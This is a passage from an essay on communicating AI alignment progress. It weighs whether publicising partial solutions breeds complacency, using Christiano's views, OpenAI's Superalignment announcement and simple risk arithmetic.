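Christiano also doubted that his tone was the problem. He spent much of his time telling machine-learning researchers that they should be *more* frightened, and they mostly didn't believe his arguments. Neither man had measured what readers concluded. The sentence confused two readers, which shows that it was unclear, but not that moderate language makes experts complacent.

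In the same exchange, Christiano said new alignment techniques might remove 25–50% of the total risk, but that more of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from thinking it much more likely that improvised methods would work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely. A reader who knew only that Christiano was fairly optimistic and worked on alignment might have attributed too much of his optimism to his research. Experts who publish a proposal can prevent this by saying how worried they would be if the proposal failed.

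### The cost of saying too little

A researcher who worries about complacency might decide not to publicise partial solutions, but people who hear only about the threat may conclude that nothing can be done. The health experiments suggest that this reaction is uncommon, though warnings did work better when they included a remedy.

Saying nothing about possible solutions could also leave useful work with too little money and too few people. Markusson and colleagues worry about too little carbon removal as well as too much. They accept that a new technique needs promoters and that some exaggeration is "virtually unavoidable". OpenAI's Superalignment announcement was also a job advertisement, which may explain some of its confidence. In it, OpenAI told machine-learning experts that the problem was "tractable" and that this was the time to switch to alignment. Such optimism may suit people who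 are deciding whether to work on a problem, but the public reads the announcement too.

Suppose that, for the listener in the earlier arithmetic, other developers have a 10% chance of adopting the alignment method if its inventors keep quiet and a 40% chance if they publicise it. Publicity then cuts the overall risk from 19% to 16%. It would lose that benefit only if it made people so complacent that the chance of adoption fell back to 10%. Most experiments have found that remedies reassure people much less than that.

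Developers could also cancel the method's benefit by taking it as permission to build more dangerous systems sooner. If that raises the conditional risk from 20% to 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%, a point higher than if nobody had publicised the method. Laboratories therefore have the most reason to be careful with developers, the audience that understands the method best. In proposals for developers, laboratories should state how capable the tested systems were and that the results don't justify building anything more capable.
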